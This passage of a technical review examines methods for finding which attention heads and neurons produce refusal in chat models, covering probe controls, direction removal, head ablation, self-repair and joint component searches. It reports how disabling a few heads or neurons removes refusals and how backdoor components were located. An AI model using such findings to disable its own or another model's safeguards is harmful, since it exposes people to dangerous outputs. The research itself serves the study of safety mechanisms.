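Length did not explain the probe's score on banners, and the four-number classifier scored only 0.614. The researchers therefore changed the banner's content but kept the probe and the banner's position, size and colour the same.

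| Replacement banner | AUROC, replacement against clean steps | AUROC, malicious banner against replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish with the same number of characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe responded to gibberish as it did to a malicious instruction, so most of its apparent success came from detecting text in a banner. The score of 0.718 means the probe may also be somewhat sensitive to meaning, but the researchers used only five harmless instructions. The test set had 20 browsing tasks, and the 95% interval around 0.489 runs from 0.327 to 0.647. The experiment covers one model and one benchmark, but anyone who probes heads for prompt injection could use the same control, because a head that responds equally to a planted command and a random sentence of the same length is a poor candidate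 for resisting injections.

### What a probe can memorise

A probe learns from examples, so it may contribute some of the accuracy itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this with probes that predict a word's part of speech. Their control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it keeps in every sentence. "Cat" might always be a verb, for instance. These tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The researchers then define

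$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

On ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on real tags, but the second could have achieved much of its score by memorising.

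Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A part-of-speech probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than one on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help the probe predict the part of speech.

Assigning a random label to each prompt doesn't help compare attention heads. A probe can't have memorized the label of a prompt it hasn't seen, so every head would score about 50% on the test set. When Li, Fan and Zhuang shuffled their training labels this way, their probe fitted them perfectly but scored 0.492 on the real test labels.

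A control task for heads should instead assign random labels to a feature that recurs across prompts, such as the main verb. A researcher could toss a coin for each verb, give every prompt with that main verb the resulting label, and test the probe on new prompts that use the same verbs. The scores below are invented.

| Head | Accuracy on harm | Accuracy on random verb labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
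| E | 96% | 90% | 6 points |
| F | 93% | 60% | 33 points |

Head E would rank higher than head F on accuracy, but its output identifies the verb so clearly that a probe could learn which verbs tend to appear in harmful requests. A probe on head F has less opportunity to do this. Head E may still also encode harm, so Barez and colleagues describe low selectivity as a sign that a researcher cannot tell what the probe has used.

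Hewitt and Liang also found that training part-of-speech probes on fewer examples made them more selective, which gives some support to Zheng and colleagues' two-example filter. But training on fewer examples also substantially reduced accuracy on a harder grammatical task, so it can make a probe miss information that is there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects that control tasks with random tags are fairly trivial and unlike natural language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels, including the bits that describe the probe. A probe that memorises many separate cases takes more bits to describe, so this measure penalises memorisation without requiring a control task.

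### Signals copied from earlier layers

Suppose an early layer adds a vector $a\,u$ to the residual stream at position $j$ whenever a request is harmful. If we leave out layer normalisation and hold attention fixed, a later head's output at position $i$, before the output projection, changes by

$$\Delta r_i=A_{ij}\,a\,W_V u$$

The head's output also carries the signal, unless the head gives position $j$ negligible attention or its value matrix maps $u$ to zero. A probe can therefore detect harm from the head's output even though the head played no part in detecting it.

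A linear probe can score well even on a head with random weights. If the averages for harmful and harmless prompts differ by 0.31 standard deviations in each of the residual stream's 4,096 numbers, and these numbers vary independently, the two averages are about 20 standard deviations apart overall. A random projection down to a head's 128 numbers preserves about 1/32 of the squared distance. This leaves a separation of about 3.5 standard deviations, enough for a linear probe to reach 96% accuracy. Real activations are correlated, so the figure would differ, but the example shows why hundreds of heads might score alike.

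Hewitt and Liang saw a similar effect when they ran ELMo's word embeddings through an untrained network. Part-of-speech probes on its output were 96.3% accurate, almost as good as probes on the trained layers. The untrained network had learned nothing about grammar and only passed on information about the words.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this also happens with harmful requests. Probes on the first layer of three models reached 94% to 98% accuracy on the original sources, so most of the distinction in later layers could come from the first. Last-layer probes also scored above 99% on base versions of the models, which had no alignment training, so such a score cannot be evidence of a mechanism that refusal training created.

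Conditional probing tries to measure what a component adds. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on a baseline $B$ together with the representation $\phi$ they are studying, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the representation. The result is the difference in performance:

$$\text{Perf}([B;\phi])-\text{Perf}([B;0])$$

Researchers applied conditional probing to whole layers. In ELMo, a standard comparison with word embeddings gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so part of the apparent loss in the second layer was of information that the embeddings already supplied.

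For a head, $B$ could be the residual stream at the last token, taken just before the head's layer, and $\phi$ could be the head's output at that token. The head could then raise the score by bringing in new information from earlier tokens, but not by repeating what this position already contains. If the baseline already classifies 99% of prompts correctly, accuracy can barely improve. Hewitt and colleagues use cross-entropy, which can still register a gain in confidence. But a small gain doesn't rule out a causal role for the head, because the model might use the head's copy of the information instead of the original.

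Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, found that layers overlap considerably in the information they provide about truthfulness. They trained a probe on every head, kept the best one in each layer, and averaged the resulting scores. Replacing the simple average with learned weights changed the AUROC by at most 0.72 points. Averaging did outperform a single layer, so the overlap was not complete.

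### Directions the model may not use

A probe's weight vector is also a direction, and researchers can do three things with it. They can detect a behaviour by measuring how far an activation extends along the direction. They can steer the model by adding or subtracting a multiple of it. Or they can remove the activation's entire component along it, which changes $h$ to

$$h'=h-(h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$$

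where $\hat v$ is the direction scaled to length 1. Steering tests whether the direction is sufficient to change the behaviour, and removal tests whether it is necessary.

In 2026 an independent researcher compared the three uses in an online post that was not peer reviewed. The experiments tested refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in four model families, using directions computed from either the difference between class averages or logistic regression. The post says that every direction detected its behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91, but its table lists 0.49 for one Mistral direction. It also says that every direction could steer its behaviour. Removal was much less consistent than detection or steering.

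| Model and behaviour | Removing the difference between averages | Removing the logistic regression direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Reduced refusal | Reduced refusal |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Raised refusal by 3 points | Reduced refusal |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Reduced sycophancy | No effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Did not reduce refusal | Failed at three of four checkpoints |

According to the post, the problem comes from features such as length or formality that vary within each class and also differ between classes. The difference between the class averages can then reflect length as well as refusal, just as it can reflect topic.

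Suppose the residual stream has two numbers. The model refuses when the first exceeds 0.5, and the second represents prompt length. Harmful prompts average (1, 0) and harmless ones average (0, −3), so the difference is (1, 3). This direction separates the averages easily, and subtracting it from the harmful average gives (0, −3), which stops the refusal. But removing only the component along this direction changes (1, 0) to (0.9, −0.3), so the model still refuses.

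The post's account also leaves out the effect on harmless prompts. In the example, the same removal changes their average from (0, −3) to (0.9, −0.3), so the model now refuses them too. Removing the direction of the difference between two averages always makes the averages identical. A test that counted refusals only on harmful prompts would suggest that the direction did nothing, even though removing it erased the distinction between the classes.

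The proposed correction removes the direction along which prompts of the same class vary most, then recomputes the difference. If that direction is length, the example's new difference is (1, 0), and removing it stops the refusal. For Gemma-2, removing the corrected direction lowered refusal by 17 percentage points. The post recommends the correction whenever the cosine similarity between the original and corrected directions is below 0.80. The similarity was 0.54 for Gemma-2 and 0.12 for Mistral, but at least 0.92 for refusal in Llama-3.

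According to the post, the difference between averages is the best direction for classification only if both classes have the same covariance, meaning their measurements vary and correlate in the same way. Even then, another direction may be better. Guo and colleagues give the best linear direction as $\Sigma^{-1}d$, where $d$ is the difference between averages and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the classes. In the example, if length has ten times the variance of the first number and the two are uncorrelated, this direction is (1, 0.3). Removing it lowers the harmful average's first number to 0.08 and stops the refusal. This could explain why logistic regression did better on Gemma-2, but not why it failed on sycophancy in Llama-3, where the correction changed nothing.

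The researcher acknowledges that two behaviours and four model families are a small sample, that later layers might rebuild a signal after it is removed, and that the method covers only linear directions. The 0.80 threshold also came from the same results the post uses to show that it works. The recommended procedure found a direction whose removal reduced the behaviour in 17 of 22 cases and raised an alarm in the other five, but only tests on new models could show whether the threshold holds.

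This criticism applies less to the refusal directions of Arditi and colleagues, who selected only directions whose removal stopped refusals. Researchers usually don't test probes on individual heads this way. They could remove a probe's direction from one head's output and leave the rest of that output intact, but if the behaviour continued, the model might be using the same signal from other heads that had copied it.

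## Testing selected heads by removing them

Most tests of candidate heads disable the whole head, rather than erasing a single direction, and count how many harmful requests the model then answers. If the count rises, refusal may have depended on the head's normal output, or whatever replaced that output may itself have disrupted the model. If the count stays the same, the head may be irrelevant, or other components may have compensated for its loss.

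Controls can narrow these possibilities. One is to remove an equal number of random heads, as Zheng and colleagues did. The random heads should come from the same layers as the selected ones, because a change in an early layer passes through more of the network than a change in a late one. Scores on ordinary tasks show whether the removal has impaired refusal specifically or the model's abilities in general. Researchers also need to check that the replies still make sense.

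Scores on ordinary tasks can show when a removal has damaged the whole model. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) searched for the components behind a backdoor, in this case a hidden phrase that makes a model refuse any request containing it. Removing the components found by one version of the search stopped the phrase from triggering refusals, but only because the model no longer worked. Its accuracy fell from 72.5% to zero on GSM8K, and from 68.8% to 25.9% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

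### What takes the head's place

Researchers disable a head in several ways. Zero ablation replaces its output with zeros. Mean ablation substitutes the head's average output over a set of reference prompts, and resample ablation substitutes its output on a different prompt. Researchers can also flatten the head's attention, so that it still averages the value vectors of all available tokens but gives each token the same weight.

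The invented head from the first section shows how much the choice can matter. It writes 3.15 for "steal a car" and 1.15 for "wash a car", and the slot it writes to already holds 1. Suppose the model refuses when the total exceeds 2.5.

| What the head writes for "steal a car" | Output | Total | Does the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its normal output | 3.15 | 4.15 | Yes |
| Zero | 0 | 1.00 | No |
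| Its mean over the two prompts | 2.15 | 3.15 | Yes |
| Its output for "wash a car" | 1.15 | 2.15 | No |
| The result of flat attention over values 4, 0 and 2 | 2.00 | 3.00 | Yes |

Two of the four replacements would lead a researcher to call the head necessary for this refusal, and two would not.

Researchers have no agreed default for what should replace a removed head's output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value, because nothing makes it neutral for a component, and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains why researchers regard zero ablation as more aggressive. Even if a head is irrelevant to the task, setting its output to zero can push later components into states they don't normally enter. Mean ablation disturbs them less because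 it keeps the part of the head's output that is the same on every prompt.

### Ships, a score based on removal

Zhou and colleagues used removal to select heads as well as to test them. Their Safety Head ImPortant Score, or Ships, compares the model's next-token probabilities on a harmful request before and after disabling head $c$. With $p_v$ for the original probability of token $v$ and $p'_v$ for its probability without the head, the score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

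$$\text{Ships}(q, c) = \sum_v p_v \ln\frac{p_v}{p'_v}$$

The score is zero if nothing changes and grows as the distributions move apart. It needs only the probabilities for one token, so the model doesn't have to generate a reply for each head. Zhou and colleagues argue that chat models begin their refusals in very similar ways, so any departure from the usual opening suggests that the model is moving towards answering.

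That assumption matters because the score, like Huang and colleagues' projection score, has no sign. In the invented example below, "I" and "Sorry" begin refusals and "Sure" begins an answer.

| Head removed | "I" | "Sorry" | "Sure" | Ships | Fall in the chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | – | – |
| X | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Y | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.46 | 0 |
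| Z | 0.98 | 0.019 | 0.001 | 0.46 | −0.10 |

Only removing X makes the model more likely to answer. Removing Y changes how the refusal begins, and removing Z makes refusal almost certain, yet Y and Z both rank above X.

An appendix to *SafeSeek* defines Ships differently, as the average fall in the probability of refusal, with any rise counted as zero. By that definition, X would be the only head with a positive score. This may be a better measure, but Zhou and colleagues didn't use it to get their results. They used their own score only to choose candidate heads, which they then tested on full replies.

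### The dataset score and the Sahara search

The basic score ranks heads for one request at a time. To find heads that matter across many requests, Zhou and colleagues take the top layer's residual-stream vector for each harmful prompt and stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix $M$. A singular value decomposition, $M = U\Sigma V^\top$, breaks $M$ into features ordered by strength. Each column of $U$ describes how strongly one feature appears in each prompt relative to the other prompts.

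They repeat the decomposition with the head disabled and measure how far the leading columns have turned. If $U_\theta$ and $U_{\mathcal A}$ hold the first $r_{\text{main}}$ columns before and after, the score adds up the principal angles between the two subspaces:

$$\text{Ships}(Q, c) = \sum_{r=1}^{r_{\text{main}}} \arccos\big(\sigma_r\big), \qquad \sigma_r = r\text{th singular value of } U_\theta^\top U_{\mathcal A}$$

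This version also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether removing a head strengthens or weakens a feature. For example, a single feature might have strengths 3, 3 and 3 on three prompts. If removing a head changes them to 3, 3 and 0, the angle is about 35°. If it changes them to 3, 3 and 6, the angle is about 19°, although the feature has become stronger. If it weakens them to 1, 1 and 1, the angle is zero, because $U$ records only the proportions between prompts. A head that supported refusal equally on every prompt could therefore score low, at least when one feature dominates.

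The Safety Attention Head AttRibution Algorithm, or Sahara, uses this score to build a group of heads. It starts with an empty group, tries adding each head in the model, and keeps the one that gives the group the highest score. It then repeats this with that head disabled, usually stopping at five heads or fewer. Zhou and colleagues report that the search takes six GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 850 for methods that generate a full reply at each step.

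Sahara adds one head at a time, so it can miss a pair in which each head compensates for the loss of the other. If removing either head alone changes nothing, neither will look worth adding first.

### How much one head can change

For each harmful request, Zhou and colleagues flattened the highest-scoring head's attention and had the model generate a reply of up to 128 tokens. Averaged over three sets of requests, the rate of harmful responses rose from 4% to 64% for Llama-2-7B-chat and from 27% to 55% for Vicuna-7B, another chat model. One head contains about 0.006% of the Llama model's parameters.

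The effect depended on the prompt format. Those figures come from a plain template without a system prompt. With Meta's official format and system prompt, the intact Llama model answered none of the requests, and the altered one answered over 30%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a system prompt adds protection by telling the model how to behave.

Zhou and colleagues also flattened all 1,024 heads of the Llama model one at a time. Most had a negligible effect on harmful responses, and the few that mattered were the same on two sets of requests. This is better than comparing with a random sample of heads, because it includes every other head in the same layer. It is also strong evidence that the results don't come from general fragility. But for groups of heads, they report no comparison with random groups of the same size.

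Their check for coherence is partial. They counted a reply as harmful if it contained no phrase from a list of refusal terms, but treated highly repetitive replies and those under 32 tokens as harmless. These filters visibly affected the results. The harmful-response rate generally peaked at about three heads, then fell as removing larger groups made the model produce nonsense. A fluent reply that ignored the request would still count as harmful, and a harmful answer with a caveat would count as a refusal because the list includes "However" and "illegal".

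Zhou and colleagues tested the altered Llama model on five reading and reasoning benchmarks, including BoolQ and WinoGrande, and found little loss of ordinary ability. Versions of the model with flattened heads usually scored higher than versions pruned with SparseGPT or Wanda, two standard methods for deleting weights. All five benchmarks use fixed answer choices, so they provide little evidence about the quality of longer replies.

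The ten highest-scoring heads in each model also overlapped substantially, whichever way Zhou and colleagues disabled them. Both models are fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, so the shared heads probably date from before their separate chat training. The researchers also gave the aligned model the attention weights of its base version and left everything else unchanged. The model remained nearly as safe as before, so whatever refusal training had changed in the attention weights was evidently not essential. This makes it less likely that the training built special refusal heads. It may instead have taught other parts of the network to use information that existing heads already supplied.

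### When flattening and scaling down disagree

Zhou and colleagues compared flattening with scaling down a head's value vectors until its output is almost zero, which amounts to zero ablation. The table shows the change in the Llama model's harmful-response rate, in percentage points, when they disabled one to five heads.

| How they chose the heads | Requests | Flattened attention | Output scaled down |
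|---|---|---|---|
| For the whole dataset | MaliciousInstruct | +63 to +72 | +1 to +3 |
| For the whole dataset | JailbreakBench | +58 to +68 | −1 to 0 |
| For each request | MaliciousInstruct | +28 to +66 | +7 to +32 |
| For each request | JailbreakBench | +39 to +62 | +3 to +45 |

At the dataset level, flattening a single head undid most of the model's refusals, while nearly silencing as many as five made almost no difference. The two methods' top ten heads also barely overlapped. It is unclear from the paper whether both columns of a row refer to the same heads. If each method disabled its own top-ranked heads, the choice of heads could explain part of the difference.

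Zhou and colleagues conclude that these heads extract crucial safety information. With flat attention, a head can no longer pick out the words that make a request harmful, so the model treats the request as harmless. They attribute the weak effect of scaling to redundancy in large models, where a component's influence may persist after its removal.

Scaling a head's output to zero removes all the information in it, including anything about harm. Flattening removes at most that much, since the result is still an average of the prompt's value vectors. If both columns do refer to the same heads, losing their information cannot by itself explain why flattening did so much more damage. The output of the flattened heads must also have affected the rest of the network.

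Attention sinks could explain this. Suppose a head normally gives 0.97 of its attention to the first of ten tokens, which has a value of 0.1, and divides the remaining 0.03 among the other nine, which each have a value of 4. Its output is about 0.22, so silencing it changes little. If its attention is flattened instead, its output rises to 3.61. Flattening therefore adds a large, unfamiliar signal at every position, which may disrupt refusal even if refusal never depended on the head.

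*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls this effect spoofing, meaning that the replacement gives later components misleading information instead of only removing information. To address this, the paper replaces the output with the constant that gives the lowest model loss. Any further damage from a different constant is then due entirely to spoofing. This definition doesn't cover flattening, because a flattened output still varies with the prompt, but the same reasoning applies. If replacing the output with zero leaves refusal intact, the damage from a different replacement comes from that replacement rather than from the loss of the original output.

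An abnormal signal can't be the whole explanation, because flattening most other heads did not affect refusals. Flattening also appears to have harmed performance on ordinary tasks less than scaling did, which would be surprising if it simply disrupted the network. The selected heads seem to have a particular influence on refusal. Their flattened output may even resemble what they produce for harmless requests, causing later layers to treat the request as harmless. This would be close to Zhou and colleagues' interpretation, except that the harm to refusal would come from a misleading signal instead of a missing one.

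The difference between flattening and scaling is less clear-cut for Vicuna. When heads were chosen for the whole dataset, flattening them raised its harmful-response rate by an average of 33 percentage points on JailbreakBench, compared with 8 for scaling. On MaliciousInstruct, flattening added 11 points and scaling added 13.

Resample ablation could help decide between the explanations. A researcher could replace the selected head's output with its output on a closely matched harmless request, which would be normal but lack the information about harm. If refusals stopped, the head's information would matter. If they continued, the abnormal output under flat attention would be the more likely cause of the earlier drop in refusals. A simpler check would be to measure how much flattening attention increases the norm of each head's output.

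### When other components compensate

Scaling could also have failed because other components took over. In the first section's table, the model could sometimes refuse without the original head because a second head already wrote enough. In real models, later components often change after a removal in ways that restore part of the original result, which researchers call self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how later layers compensate when an attention layer is removed. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport a player is known for. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts, then measured how much every later layer contributed to the score of the model's preferred answer. In some cases, another attention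 layer increased its contribution. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the preferred answer's score, also lowered it less. For removals in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

Earlier researchers suspected that dropout caused self-repair, but the Chinchilla model shows self-repair and was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues warn that a small removal effect doesn't prove a component is unimportant, and suggest that more important components may even be more robust to removal.

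Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at individual heads on ordinary text. They define a head's direct effect as the amount its output adds to the score, or logit, of the correct next token, not counting anything it does through later components. Then

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later heads across several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. The model might compensate fully for a head's removal on one token and barely on the next, and sometimes it did better without the head.

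Part of this has nothing to do with backup heads. The final layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the factor falls to $S'$ and everything that remains is scaled up. For a head in the last layer of a model whose attention and feed-forward modules run in parallel,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

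With an original logit of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the change is 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% difference in scale offsets nearly two fifths of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

The type of ablation also affects this. Rushing and Nanda examined the tokens on which one head in a small model contributed most. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of them with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor fixed. Zhou and colleagues' scaling method is close to zero ablation, so its small effect on refusals could partly reflect this rescaling. Rescaling is unlikely to be the main reason, because flattened heads pass through the same normalisation.

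Another mechanism is the erasure described earlier for heads A and B, which weakens when there is less to erase. Recent work suggests that this relationship is common even in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, measured what each layer adds to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer's output tended to partly oppose the previous layer's, with a typical cosine similarity of about −0.2. Each layer also adjusted its correction to the strength of the output it was correcting. If heads behave as whole layers do, removing one will often also remove part of the next layer's opposition, so the net effect will understate what the head wrote.

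None of these studies measured refusal, and a refusal spans many tokens, so compensation on the first token may not predict what happens to the whole reply. The studies still show why a null result should be interpreted carefully. *Attention Is Where You Attack* reports that removing the heads that attend most to the system prompt left refusal almost unchanged. A high attention share is therefore weak evidence that a head is critical to refusal, though other heads may have compensated for the removed ones.

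Zheng et al. and Huang et al. disabled heads in groups, which leaves fewer backup heads to compensate. This also does more general damage to the model, so the comparison with random heads becomes more important as the group grows.

### Searching for components together

Yu and colleagues' *SafeSeek* looks for the whole group at once. It gives every component $u$ an adjustable number $z_u$ and turns it into a switch:

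$$m_u = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_u}}, \qquad \hat m_u = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } m_u > 0.5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The model runs with each component's output multiplied by $\hat m_u$, so a component is either fully on or off. Training then adjusts all the switches together. Rounding to 0 or 1 would normally block the gradients that training relies on, so the method computes them as if the rounding step had not taken place. (The collapsed model described at the start of this section came from a version without this rounding.) In its general form, the search minimises

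$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(y\mid x;\text{full model})\,\big\|\,p(y\mid x;\text{switched model})\big)\Big] + \lambda\sum_u m_u$$

The first term keeps the switched model's behaviour close to the original, and the second turns off as many components as possible. For refusal, Yu and colleagues train two sets of switches. One set should keep a small group of components with which the model still refuses, and the other should keep a large remainder with which it no longer refuses. A joint search can find two heads that back each other up because it can lower both switches together, whereas Sahara can find them only if removing the first head alone has some benefit.

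The search can cover attention heads, neurons or both. Yu and colleagues use "neuron" broadly for any single output of a weight matrix, including those inside attention modules. The table shows how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct behaved after they removed the components each search found. A judge model rated the replies. The intact model had a harmful-response rate of 0.8% on requests like those used in the search and 7.9% on AgentHarm, a separate benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, and it scored 69.7% on MMLU.

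| Components searched | Share removed | Harmful-response rate, similar requests | Harmful-response rate, AgentHarm | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads only | 8.89% of heads | 60.2% | 60.0% | 59.3% |
| Neurons only | 0.32% of neurons | 96.1% | 96.6% | 64.2% |
| Heads and neurons | 3.03% of heads, 0.79% of neurons | 96.9% | 81.5% | 64.2% |

Heads were the least effective unit to turn off. After the search turned off about 91 of them, the model still gave no harmful answer to four in ten harmful requests, and its MMLU score fell by ten points. Searching among neurons reduced refusals more and damaged general ability less. This agrees with Wei and colleagues' view that the parts critical to safety are smaller than a head. It doesn't show that refusal lies outside attention, since some of the neurons may belong to attention modules.

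The result for heads also looks quite different from Zhou and colleagues' finding that flattening one head can undo most refusals. The two studies used different models and different interventions. *SafeSeek* silences heads, and silencing up to five heads chosen for the whole dataset had done almost nothing in Llama-2. The two studies suggest that refusal is more robust to losing a few heads than to a few heads producing the wrong output.

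Searching for components jointly carries its own risk of overstated results. Zhou and colleagues ranked heads by a change in the model's internal state or its first token, then tested the top-ranked heads on full replies. Yu and colleagues instead trained the switches directly to end refusals, choosing from an enormous number of possible combinations. Their result shows that removing the chosen components is enough to stop refusal, but many other combinations might do the same. The AgentHarm result helps, because the search didn't use those tasks. Two checks that Yu and colleagues don't report would each help more: repeating the search from different starting points and counting the shared components, and removing the same number of random components.

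They also claim that the small group of components is sufficient for refusal. With only 0.32% of heads and 1.38% of neurons left on, the Llama model's harmful-response rate was zero on both sets of requests. These shares differ from those in the table's last row, so the group that can refuse by itself is not the group whose removal ends refusal, although the paper treats them as one circuit. A reduced network could also reach a rate of zero by refusing everything or writing gibberish. To show that the safeguard works, the test would also have to include harmless requests and get recognisable answers to them.
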